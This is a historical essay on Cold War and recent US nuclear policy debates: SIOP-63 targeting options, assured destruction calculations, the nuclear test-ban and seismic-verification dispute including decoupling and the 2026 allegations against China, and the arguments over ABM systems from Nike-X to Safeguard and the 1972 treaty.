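In October 1961 the Joint Chiefs issued new instructions for the second plan, SIOP-63, which divided the targets into three tasks. Task I covered nuclear forces, Task II covered other military targets outside major cities, and Task III covered military forces, industry and government inside those cities. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes five ways of combining the tasks.

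| Option | Circumstances | Attack | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Pre-emptive | Nuclear forces | Everything else |
| II | Pre-emptive | Nuclear and other military forces outside cities | Forces assigned to cities |
| III | Soviet attack detected | Nuclear forces | Everything else |
| IV | Soviet attack detected | Nuclear and other military forces outside cities | Forces assigned to cities |
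| V | Soviet attack detected | All three groups | Nothing by design |

McNamara explained the reasoning to NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962, in a speech drafted by William Kaufmann, a RAND political scientist who had long made the same argument. If the United States spared Soviet cities at first and kept enough weapons to destroy them later, Soviet leaders would have a reason to spare American cities too. The logic is sound if both governments understand the offer, can see which targets the other is hitting and still control their own forces.

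SAC doubted all of this. Power had told the Joint Chiefs early in 1961 that the old instructions were good enough. General Lyman Lemnitzer, their chairman, doubted that anyone would ever use Option III. SAC's historians observed that nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would accept McNamara's reasoning. They also warned that there were too few missiles to keep any in a protected reserve, and that a nuclear attack would probably wreck the communications needed to choose among options. McNamara's analysts could not solve the communications problem by redrafting the plan. An independent study for the Joint Chiefs had also found, in December 1960, that a fairly small missile attack could destroy the few protected sites from which leaders could give orders.

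Power also made outside checks harder. In August 1961 the Navy sent Omaha the results of a war game of SIOP-62 that it had run with civilian contractors. Power complained of a possible security breach, stopped his staff's manual war games and had the material destroyed. The Joint Chiefs then barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans. The Navy denied that any secrets had leaked.

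SIOP-63 took effect on 1 August 1962. Two of McNamara's analysts, former RAND economist Alain Enthoven and a colleague, advised him that the planners had followed the guidance and that he had no need to disapprove the plan, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. McNamara asked for tables of the damage and casualties expected from each option and put Enthoven in charge of getting them.

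Much of SIOP-62 survived. The new instructions still required a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage to most nuclear targets, and enough weapons for Task III to do significant damage to 70 per cent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. The forces committed to the plan had 3,419 weapons, about 5 per cent more than a year earlier. Fallout on neighbouring countries still exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits in some cases. Burr (2007) adds in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area, and that SIOP-63 shaped American war plans until the mid-1970s. The Joint Chiefs described the changes for the next plan, SIOP-64, as minor.

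So Kistiakowsky's criticism contributed to a real change in what a president could order, but it barely affected the percentages that had worried him.

### Assured destruction

McNamara soon found that a strategy of sparing cities could be as expensive as one of attacking them, because a force meant to destroy Soviet nuclear weapons has to grow whenever the Soviet force grows. In 1961 he asked Hickey what a strategy of controlled response would require, and Hickey's answer included a new Minuteman missile, a new Polaris missile and several advanced aircraft weapons. Charles Hitch, the Pentagon's comptroller and another economist from RAND, told McNamara that December that Hickey had exaggerated the requirements.

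There was also technical evidence that attacking Soviet forces could not protect American cities for long. The study of December 1960, which reached the White House with the *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy, March 31* (1961), assumed that an American first strike could destroy 90 per cent of fixed Soviet missile sites. If the Soviet Union deployed mobile missiles or missiles it could launch on warning, more than three-quarters of an unprotected American population would still die. But both countries should be able to keep a force that could retaliate.

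From the end of 1963 McNamara therefore judged the size of American forces mainly by *assured destruction*, the ability to destroy a set share of Soviet population and industry after absorbing an attack. This standard built on the second-strike idea by specifying how much destruction was required, which he put in 1965 at a quarter to a third of the population and about two-thirds of industry.

To find out how many weapons this took, Enthoven's analysts needed a common measure for bombs of different sizes. By the cube-root rule, the area that a blast destroys grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. The *equivalent megatons* of a force are therefore

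N × Y^(2/3),

where N is the number of weapons and Y the yield of each in megatons. One weapon of 8 megatons counts as 4 equivalent megatons, because it destroys four times the area that a one-megaton weapon does. Eight weapons of one megaton count as 8, although the total energy is the same.

The analysts then calculated what different numbers of one-megaton weapons would do to the Soviet Union of 1972, with a projected population of 247 million. Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith published the results in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971).

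| Equivalent megatons delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

The first weapons hit the largest cities and later ones hit smaller places, so each additional weapon does less damage. Increasing the number delivered from 400 to 800 adds only one percentage point of industrial damage. The analysts concluded that it was not worth buying the weapons to deliver more than about 400. The force itself has to be larger than the number delivered. If half the weapons survive a Soviet attack and 80 per cent of those get through, delivering 400 takes a force of 1,000.

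The conversion to equivalent megatons was a calculation, as were the damage estimates, given assumptions about where people lived and where the weapons would fall, but stopping at 400 equivalent megatons was a choice. Estimated industrial damage levels off sharply at about 200. Estimated deaths have no obvious stopping point, since going from 400 to 800 would kill another 22 million people, as many as going from 200 to 400. McNamara later lowered the required level of destruction to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry. A force of 200 equivalent megatons would nearly have met that requirement, but he did not cut the force to match.

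The curve also could not show how much damage would deter a Soviet leader, because that depended on what the leader feared. Bundy wrote in 1969 that any real government would consider it a catastrophic blunder to bring even one hydrogen bomb down on one of its own cities. If he was right, a far smaller force would have been enough, provided it could survive an attack. Enthoven could answer that a government has to allow for a reckless opponent and for its own mistakes, which is a reason to add some margin to the force but not a way to determine how much.

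The standard still gave McNamara a reason to refuse requests for more weapons, and he held the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles when the Air Force wanted more. The standard did much less to change the war plan. SAC went on aiming most of its weapons at military targets, and the damage expectancies in the SIOP stayed high.

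## The dispute over a nuclear test ban, 1957 to 1963

PSAC's argument over whether to stop testing nuclear weapons lasted for years, and this time eminent physicists were on both sides.

### Clean bombs and a second opinion

In June 1957 American diplomats in London were proposing a temporary halt to tests as part of a disarmament agreement. On 24 June Lawrence, Teller and their colleague Mark Mills went to the White House with Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed a test ban. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957), the three physicists said that they could already build a hydrogen bomb with 95 per cent less fallout, and that further development would make the fallout "essentially negligible". They strongly implied that this would take four or five more years of testing.

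The technical claim was largely sound. Most of the dangerous fallout comes from fission, and designers can reduce it by replacing the uranium around the fusion fuel with a material that does not split. A bomb tested in the Pacific in July 1956 had already drawn about 95 per cent of its energy from fusion. But a ten-megaton bomb that drew only 5 per cent of its energy from fission would still produce 500 kilotons of fission yield, more than thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Replacing the uranium also reduces the total yield, so a clean bomb is weaker than a dirty one of the same weight, and clean bombs never became the standard American weapon.

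Two days later Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, as Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* records. That was more than the physicists had promised. He said he would still try to negotiate a test ban, with strict conditions. Dulles, who had also heard the physicists, urged him not to change his position.

Eisenhower heard the opposite advice on 29 October from Isidor Rabi, who chaired the committee that became PSAC a few weeks later. Rabi thought Soviet missile warheads probably had a weakness that their designers would learn to remove through more tests, so the United States should study stopping tests soon. He argued that if both sides kept testing, American weapons would improve but the Soviet Union would catch up. With Strauss in the room, he said it had been a great mistake to accept the views of Teller and Lawrence. According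 to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Eisenhower asked whether the two groups respected each other, then told the scientists to get together and "see how they resolve the matter".

Physicists could in principle settle part of the dispute, such as whether a country could test in secret, but they could not settle in the same way whether an existing lead was worth more than better weapons. In April 1958 PSAC advised that a halt after that summer's tests would preserve American technical superiority for at least several years. According to findings from 1958 published by the State Department, a halt would also leave designers without significant improvements in light warheads for Polaris and later missiles, and without usable designs for small clean weapons or cheap battlefield ones. Teller and PSAC could agree on these losses and still disagree about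 a ban.

### How to recognise an underground explosion

An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. An underground explosion may release none, so other countries have to rely mainly on seismographs, which record waves travelling through the earth. An explosion pushes the rock outwards on all sides, so the first movement at every station should be a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so stations in two opposite quarters around it record a push first, and stations in the other two record a pull. A clear initial pull at even one station is therefore good evidence of an earthquake.

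When an event is small, the ground's constant vibration can hide this first movement. The station still registers something, but nobody can tell what it was. The threshold for identifying an explosion is therefore higher than the *detection threshold*, which is the smallest yield that a network will register with a stated level of confidence. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reported that the existing American system was 90 to 100 per cent certain to detect an underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more but could not identify it as nuclear.

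Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so monitoring for smaller tests also picks up many more earthquakes. By one American estimate, a proposed network in the Soviet Union would detect about 300 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion.

### The Geneva experts

Scientists from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva from 1 July to 20 August 1958. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories led the Americans. The governments had asked the scientists whether a control system could detect violations of a test ban, not whether a ban was desirable.

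The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* says the experts recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships, spaced 1,000 to 3,500 kilometres apart. The important threshold for underground tests was five kilotons. The experts estimated that at about that yield, the network would be unable to distinguish 20 to 100 continental earthquakes a year from explosions, so inspectors would have to visit the sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* adds that each team would need to search 40 to 80 square miles, because the instruments could not locate the event more precisely.

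The experts concluded that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. The system might miss a three-kiloton test, so calling it "effective" meant judging that such a test would not matter much, which went somewhat beyond seismology. The estimates also had a weak foundation, because the experts had to extrapolate from the only underground nuclear explosion that had provided suitable measurements, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957.

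Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October, and within days the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing. By then American scientists had new measurements from that month's Hardtack II underground tests. The signals were weaker than the experts had predicted, so the Geneva network could monitor explosions of about 20 kilotons roughly as well as they had said it would monitor explosions of five. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. PSAC announced the revision in January 1959. This was honest but awkward for the negotiators, who had to tell the Soviet delegation that the agreed technical basis for the talks was wrong.

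An American panel looked for ways to restore the monitoring system's lost capability. It proposed about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, which would raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. It also suggested placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. According to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, these stations would greatly improve the identification of earthquakes as weak as a one-kiloton test. The proposal was technically reasonable, but it meant asking a secretive government to accept many more foreign instruments on its territory.

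Teller felt vindicated. Strauss (1958), in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, noted that Teller had warned him in July that the delegation was misinformed about detecting underground tests. Teller was right about that, but he was less fair when he added that the advice of Rabi, Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher, another PSAC physicist, had been "invariably wrong". He also said that 20-kiloton tests could pass undetected, although the main difficulty was identifying them.

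By then Teller directed Livermore, and he was ready to resign to speak publicly. Strauss suggested that he write to the president. Teller expected that the White House staff would send the letter to James Killian, now Eisenhower's science adviser, and that Eisenhower would see only "a brief and disparaging version" or nothing at all. PSAC had given Eisenhower a second source of advice, and Teller feared it was becoming his only source.

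### Decoupling

Early in 1959 Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who had written a book with Teller the year before, proposed a way to hide much larger tests. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong wave. If the bomb explodes in the middle of a large cavity, its energy heats the gas there, and the pressure on the walls can stay low enough for the rock to spring back undamaged. Physicists call such an explosion *decoupled* from the rock. Latter and his colleagues predicted that a cavity in salt could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300.

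Bethe checked the theory, found it correct and presented it to the Soviet delegation in Geneva late in 1959. He later admitted that presenting it had embarrassed him, because doing so implied that the Russians might cheat on an enormous scale.

The Sterling test of 3 December 1966 measured how much a cavity muffles a real nuclear explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission set off a 380-ton explosion in a Mississippi salt cavity left by an earlier test of about five kilotons. The cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, so Latter had overestimated the muffling roughly fourfold. The cavity diameters in the table come from a rule of thumb for deep salt, which gives about 50 metres for one kiloton and grows with the cube root of the yield.

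| Actual yield | Cavity diameter | Salt to remove | Apparent yield, predicted factor of 300 | Apparent yield, measured factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 50 m | 65,000 m³ | 3 tons | 14 tons |
| 5 kilotons | 86 m | 330,000 m³ | 17 tons | 71 tons |
| 20 kilotons | 136 m | 1.3 million m³ | 67 tons | 290 tons |
| 100 kilotons | 232 m | 6.5 million m³ | 330 tons | 1,400 tons |

Even with the lower factor, the network designed in Geneva could not have identified any of these explosions, so the correction from 300 to 70 did not solve the problem of verifying a ban on all underground tests. Digging was the greater obstacle to cheating, because a country would have to remove and dispose of a very large amount of salt unnoticed.

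### What Bethe and Teller disagreed about

Teller argued that a treaty relying on seismographs would bind only the United States if the seismographs could be fooled, because a Soviet government could conceal a series of tests, while an American government could hardly hide one from Congress and the press. Time's *The Atom* reports that he thought the United States had to keep testing because there was no sure way to detect Soviet cheating at low yields or underground. He and Willard Libby, an atomic energy commissioner, also held that critics had greatly exaggerated the danger from fallout. Teller expected small, clean weapons to make a war less destructive, and nobody could develop them without tests.

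Bethe accepted that some tests might escape detection, but he argued that the United States was ahead and that one or two secret tests of a few kilotons would not change that. To gain a real advantage, the Soviet Union would need a series of tests, and a leak, a defector or a chance seismic record might expose any of them. He compared the risk of cheating with the risk of having no treaty, which would leave Soviet designers free to test whatever they liked. He also thought a ban might lead to wider agreements.

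Physics could inform this argument up to a point. Suppose 30 suspicious events occur each year, inspectors choose at random which ones to investigate, and they always find the evidence if they go to the site of a test.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single hidden test | Chance of catching at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 28% |
| 7 | 23% | 56% |
| 20 | 67% | 97% |

By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. A seismologist could tell a president that seven inspections would roughly double the chance of catching a violation. Whether a 28 per cent chance of detection would deter Khrushchev depended on how much he wanted the test and how much exposure would hurt him. To decide whether that chance was good enough, the United States had to judge how much harm an undetected test would do and how much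 a treaty was worth.

Teller tended to treat any chance of undetected cheating as reason enough to reject a treaty, a standard no arms treaty could have met. Bethe's case depended on his judgement that small secret tests would matter little, which weapon designers at Livermore disputed. Bethe had the better argument about large violations, but Teller had the better one about small tests, because one or two might teach a laboratory something useful and would probably go undetected.

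Eisenhower understood that the choice was his. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Eisenhower asked Killian to consider a ban limited to atmospheric tests and underground tests above a certain size. In February 1960 his government proposed setting the threshold for underground tests at a seismic magnitude equivalent to about 20 kilotons, with more research on detecting smaller tests. The talks had not produced a treaty when he left office.

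On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union openly resumed testing, despite a private plea from the physicist Andrei Sakharov, and the United States followed two weeks later. Opponents of a ban could fairly say that the Soviet Union had prepared a large series of tests while the United States held back. But the debate had been mainly about secret cheating, and no seismic network would have prevented the Soviet Union from resuming tests openly.

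### The treaty of 1963

The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* shows that in March 1962 American officials still saw no significant change in what Britain or the United States could detect from outside Soviet territory. They concluded that a ban on underground tests needed international control. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed on 5 August 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, and the National Security Archive (2003) describes it as dealing with the problem of fallout.

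Teller testified against ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Richards and Zavales write that people generally thought seismic methods inadequate for monitoring underground explosions in 1963. They were largely right about small or muffled tests, but the treaty exempted underground tests partly because the weapons laboratories also wanted to keep testing. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapon design, and the United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after 1963, underground.

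### Detection and testing policy in 2025 and 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because it lacks ratification by nine of the required countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Its monitoring network is already operating, with 307 of 337 planned facilities certified. Floyd (2026), the head of the treaty organisation, says the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That limit is a tenth of the threshold set in Geneva in 1958 and about 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

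The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992. In the autumn of 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy does nuclear weapons testing, and that some people took the order to mean testing missiles rather than setting off nuclear explosions. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said that Nevadans need not worry about a "mushroom cloud". According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), he was referring to subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Laboratories already did these experiments routinely.

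On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, gave "equal basis" a more serious interpretation, saying that it referred to Russian and Chinese tests that released nuclear energy (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He accused China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons, and of using decoupling to hide a test on 22 June 2020. China denies this, and its Foreign Ministry called the charge a political manoeuvre (CGTN, 2026, *China*).

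Floyd first replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, both far below 500 tonnes, and that these data alone could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible because a network can register an event it cannot identify.

Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the magnitude of the alleged explosion as 2.75, according to Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Seismologists often relate magnitude to yield in hard rock by

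magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(yield in kilotons),

which gives about five tons for an explosion packed tightly in rock. Multiplied by Sterling's factor of 70, this comes to nearly 400 tons, so the American claim is physically possible. But the formula is rough for such small events, the factor comes from salt, and a small earthquake or a few tons of chemical explosive could produce the same magnitude. A seismograph also could not have shown DiNanno what yield the Chinese had planned. The accusation must therefore depend partly on other intelligence, which outsiders cannot check.

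The American government is still studying the problem Latter raised. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel. NNSA (2026) says the experiment was meant especially to improve detection of decoupled explosions. Better instruments may lower the detection threshold, but some yields will always fall below it.

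DiNanno quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in 1961 that the political and military consequences of a violation are what count. His argument supports a firm response to proven cheating, but it does not help decide whether China cheated. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball argues that even if China did test in 2020, an American return to testing would probably lead others to follow. That is a prediction about governments, as Bethe's and Teller's were. But the United States has far more test data than China, so it has less to gain from a new round of tests. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites. The treaty would also allow short-notice inspections of suspicious events, but only once it enters into force.

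## Missile defence from 1967 to Golden Dome

The Army wanted a defence against intercontinental missiles even before the United States had deployed any of its own. According to *Advice and Dissent*, newspapers reported two months after Sputnik that the Army was asking for three years and $6.7 billion to turn an anti-aircraft missile into an anti-ballistic-missile (ABM) system. Within days they reported that the Air Force doubted the Army's plan and was developing its own system.

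By 1966 the Army's design was called Nike-X. Large radars would track approaching warheads. A long-range interceptor would explode a nuclear charge above the atmosphere to destroy them, and a faster, short-range one would attack any remaining warheads in the last seconds of their fall. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (1966), studied technical problems such as the risk of nuclear explosions blacking out the defenders' radar. Its members also estimated American deaths and discussed what they called the China problem.

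### The science advisers meet Johnson

The Joint Chiefs wanted to build the Nike-X missile defence system, but McNamara did not. The State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966) lists missile defence among five major issues they still had not settled in December 1966. On 4 January 1967 President Johnson brought both sides together with the four men who had served as White House science adviser since Sputnik. The White House minutes, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), record three choices.

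| Choice | Purpose | Cost as McNamara gave it |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment | Research would continue | None beyond research |
| A "thin" system | To stop Chinese missiles, accidental launches and nuclear blackmail, and to help protect Minuteman missiles | $4.2 billion, probably 25 to 50 per cent more, plus $250 million a year |
| Nike-X around 25 cities | To limit the damage from a Soviet attack | Officially $13 billion, realistically $20 billion, and $40 billion over ten years |

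General Earle Wheeler argued for the third on behalf of the Chiefs. He admitted that Nike-X could not cope with every attack, but said it would protect many people and make Soviet leaders more cautious in a crisis.

All four science advisers opposed a large missile defence. James Killian thought anything beyond a thin system would be "extremely dangerous". George Kistiakowsky predicted that a large defence would speed up the arms race until "all hope would be lost" for arms control, and that a thin system would grow into a large one. Jerome Wiesner had spent much of his career on air and missile defence and had concluded that the offence would always win. Donald Hornig, the adviser at the time, reported that three panels had concluded that an effective defence was not feasible. He was more open to a thin system if it would help in negotiations with Moscow.

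Herbert York, who had directed the Pentagon's research, wanted to do nothing for the time being. He conceded that fewer Americans might die if the defence was the last move in the arms race, but he did not think it would be. For example, a defence that stops 300 of 1,000 warheads lets 700 through. If the Soviet Union then builds 500 more and the defence still stops only 300, the number getting through rises to 1,200.

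The chemist Paul Doty, another veteran adviser, later wrote that the experts had agreed unanimously that a national defence against a Soviet attack would not work (Doty, *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, 1972). But Wheeler had claimed only that Nike-X would save some people, and the advisers could not refute that with physics alone. Their answer depended on a strategic prediction about how the Soviet Union would respond. McNamara had some evidence for that prediction. The Soviet Union had spent two and a half times as much on air defence as the United States, yet American planners still expected at least 85 per cent of SAC's bombers to get through.

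Johnson summed up the meeting by saying that "the Chiefs wish to go all the way; the scientists say No". If he was going to build anything, he preferred the thin system, because it might help negotiations. McNamara called the case for it marginal and warned that a programme would be almost impossible to stop once begun. In September he nevertheless announced a thin system called Sentinel, directed against China, which did not deploy a missile that could reach the American mainland until about 1981. Rathjens and Kaysen, who had both worked on nuclear policy in government, later attributed the decision to Johnson's fear that Republicans would use the issue in the 1968 election.

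### Decoys and saturation

In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who served on PSAC, made the technical argument public in a Scientific American article, "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems". They argued that even China could defeat Sentinel cheaply.

Above the atmosphere there is no air resistance, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many balloons with each warhead and put the warhead inside one of them. Clouds of fine wire can hide it from radar, and a nuclear explosion at high altitude can blind the radar for minutes. Once the objects enter the atmosphere, air resistance slows the balloons and reveals the warhead, but by then only short-range interceptors can reach it. Each of these can defend only a small area, so protecting the whole country would take very many interceptors.

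If ten missiles each release one warhead and nine balloons that look like it, defenders with 50 interceptors that never miss can attack only half of the 100 objects, so on average five warheads get through. Without the balloons, the defenders would have five interceptors for every warhead.

Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, defence analysts who supported missile defence, objected that Bethe and Garwin had credited China with sophisticated technology. The objection was reasonable, because China had not yet tested a long-range missile and a decoy that fools a radar takes skill to build. But Sentinel's designers could not test the system against decoys they had never seen, and McNamara had justified it as a defence against whatever China would have in the 1970s.

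### Safeguard

Missile defence drew little attention outside government until the Army began acquiring land for nuclear-armed interceptors near Boston, Chicago and other cities. Residents protested, and scientists who had opposed missile defence inside the government helped them.

President Nixon halted the work, and on 14 March 1969 he announced Safeguard, a new system that would use largely the same equipment, mainly to protect the Minuteman missile silos. Nixon acknowledged that even the heaviest defence of the cities "still could not prevent a catastrophic level of U.S. fatalities", which was close to what the science advisers had told Johnson. PSAC had no part in the decision. According to Garwin, John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, first brought Safeguard to the committee three days after the announcement, although Foster told senators that he had done so before it.

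Silos are easier to defend than cities because a missile force can lose hundreds of silos and still retaliate, whereas a city is lost if one warhead gets through. Safeguard's supporters could therefore present it as a way to protect the second-strike force, as Wohlstetter had urged in the 1950s. He now led the outside campaign for Safeguard with the veteran officials Dean Acheson and Paul Nitze. Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*, observed that people who had long defended deterrence were now questioning whether it was enough, while former sceptics were defending it.

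Doty divides the technical dispute into two questions. Supporters of Safeguard mostly argued about whether Minuteman was in danger, and opponents about whether Safeguard could protect it.

### How many Minuteman missiles would survive?

The danger came from the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile. In May 1969 Foster estimated that by 1975 the Soviet Union could have 500 of them, each with three warheads, and that fewer than 100 of more than 1,000 American missiles might survive an attack (The Press, *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated*, 1969). Wohlstetter told the Senate that about 5 per cent of the Minuteman force would survive. George Rathjens, who had inspected the war plan in Omaha in 1960 and was by then teaching at MIT, estimated 25 per cent or more.

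Much of the argument was about *reprogramming*, which means sending spare missiles to the targets of those that fail. An attacker needs fewer warheads if it can see which missiles have failed and replace them immediately. Wohlstetter assumed that Soviet forces could replace about 85 per cent of their failures in this way, but Rathjens thought they could not rely on doing so. Wohlstetter's best-known figure also assumed three five-megaton warheads on each missile, while Rathjens used one-megaton warheads. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told senators that such estimates also assumed different warhead accuracies and silo strengths.

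A simplified attack shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose 420 missiles carry 1,260 warheads against 1,000 silos, a fifth of the warheads fail, and each one that arrives has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its silo. If the attackers can replace every failure, they need 1,250 warheads to land one on each silo, and 50 silos survive. If they can replace none, they have to decide in advance which 260 silos get two warheads, and about 190 survive. If the CEP is also 50 per cent larger, the chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo falls to 74 per cent.

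| Chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo | Every failure replaced | No failures replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% of silos survive | 19% survive |
| 74% | 26% survive | 35% survive |

The failure rate is invented, but the table's results include both men's answers, so neither need have made an arithmetic error. Warhead size matters as much. If a five-megaton warhead has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its target, a one-megaton warhead with the same accuracy has only a 64 per cent chance, though a missile can carry more of the smaller warheads.

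Wohlstetter had little evidence that the Soviet Union could reprogram its missiles. He called the methods "well-known", but the United States had considered such a system for Minuteman and rejected it. Doty pointed out that the attackers would have to choose spare missiles and switch their targets within seconds, and would need many test salvos before they could trust the system. Hoeber and McGarvey made a better case for Wohlstetter by noting that he had also calculated an attack with more one-megaton warheads and no reprogramming, with much the same result. They complained that Rathjens's side had never answered this calculation.

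Both versions depended on a Soviet missile whose warheads could each strike a separate silo, and the forecast for that missile was wrong. Work on new SS-9 sites stopped between November 1969 and June 1970, according to Time's *The Russians Are Eight Feet Tall*, and the force never grew much beyond 300. The Soviet Union did not test independently aimed warheads until 1973. The attack that both men had calculated for the middle of the decade was therefore impossible then. By about 1980 newer Soviet missiles did threaten the silos, as Rathjens had told senators they eventually would.

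### Whether Safeguard would have helped

Rathjens argued mainly that Safeguard would save very few missiles whenever the danger came. Suppose every warhead that is not intercepted destroys one of 1,000 missile silos, the United States needs at least 100 missiles left after an attack, and Safeguard can stop 100 warheads. Enough missiles would survive an attack by 900 warheads or fewer without Safeguard, and too few would survive an attack by more than 1,000 even with it, so the system matters only between 900 and 1,000 warheads. The Soviet Union could cross that range by adding 34 missiles with three warheads each, which would take about eight months at the production rate of 50 missiles a year that the Pentagon assumed.

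Safeguard's radars were another weakness, because they were few and much easier to damage than silos. York testified that an attacker could destroy the radars or exhaust the interceptors with small, inaccurate warheads, and save the accurate ones for a "free ride" against Minuteman (Federation of American Scientists, *York Testifies on ABM*, 1969).

Hoeber and McGarvey replied that Safeguard's opponents assumed the Soviet force would grow but Safeguard would not. This was a fair criticism, and it made relative cost the central issue. If each additional interceptor costs less than the warhead it stops, the defenders can keep up. But Safeguard's expensive radars made it a poor system to expand, and by 1970 the Pentagon itself was planning smaller, cheaper radars for any larger defence of the silos. Garwin also suggested launching the Minuteman missiles once sensors had confirmed an attack.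 Hoeber and McGarvey called this reckless, because it relied on sensors and a hurried decision. In 1960, Wohlstetter had made the same objection to firing on radar evidence.

On 6 August 1969 the Senate divided 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and the vice-president's vote saved the programme. Wiesner had acknowledged that, because nobody had the vital data, "we just pick some numbers that seem rational" and use them to make a point (Time, *The ABM*).

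### The professional society's verdict

In November 1969 Wohlstetter, a member of the Operations Research Society of America, asked the society to examine his opponents' professional conduct. The opponents refused to take part. A committee of six reported in 1971, largely in his favour, and the society's council voted eight to five to publish the report, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971).

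The committee found real faults in the arguments of Rathjens, Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg. The three had counted the cost of all twelve planned Safeguard sites as the cost of defending Minuteman, although most of the sites had other purposes. Rathjens had also accused Wohlstetter of assuming that every failed missile could be replaced, and later admitted that the accusation was wrong.

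The committee's critics objected mainly to the question it had chosen. Garwin's letter in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972) points out that Congress had to decide whether Safeguard was worth building, but the committee spent most of its 63-page analysis on whether Minuteman was vulnerable. Douglas Brooks, a member of the society, thought small differences in the survival figures had no real significance because the United States also had bombers and Polaris submarines. The committee conceded near the end that the debate had failed to settle how much defence Minuteman needed, given those other forces.

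The committee also applied unequal standards of proof. Supporters had only to show that a defence would be desirable in one reasonable future, whereas opponents had to show that it would be undesirable in every reasonable future. Garwin could make no sense of this rule. It implied that a government should buy any weapon that might be useful some day, whatever it cost and however unlikely the need.

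Others objected to the procedure. One committee member, Howard Berger, had been a Pentagon official during the debate and had earlier lost a post under Rathjens. Doty thought a society should not judge people who did not belong to it or consider themselves operations researchers. The journal's editor replied that Rathjens had listed operations analysis as a specialty in a directory of scientists. Leslie Edie, the society's vice-president, added that statisticians may criticise anyone's statistics. That is true, but a signed article could have corrected Rathjens's figures without the society officially judging his conduct.

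Donald Rumsfeld, then a White House adviser to Nixon, wrote to congratulate the society. He expected experts to be "considerably more careful" in future testimony. Doty feared that fewer experts would testify. He proposed that congressional committees hire a few respected scientists who would stay out of the public debate and question the witnesses on both sides.

### The treaty of 1972 and the end of PSAC

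Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned nationwide defences and all systems based in space, at sea or in the air. Each country could have two sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The only Safeguard site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in autumn 1975, and the Army shut it down within months because Congress had cut off its funding.

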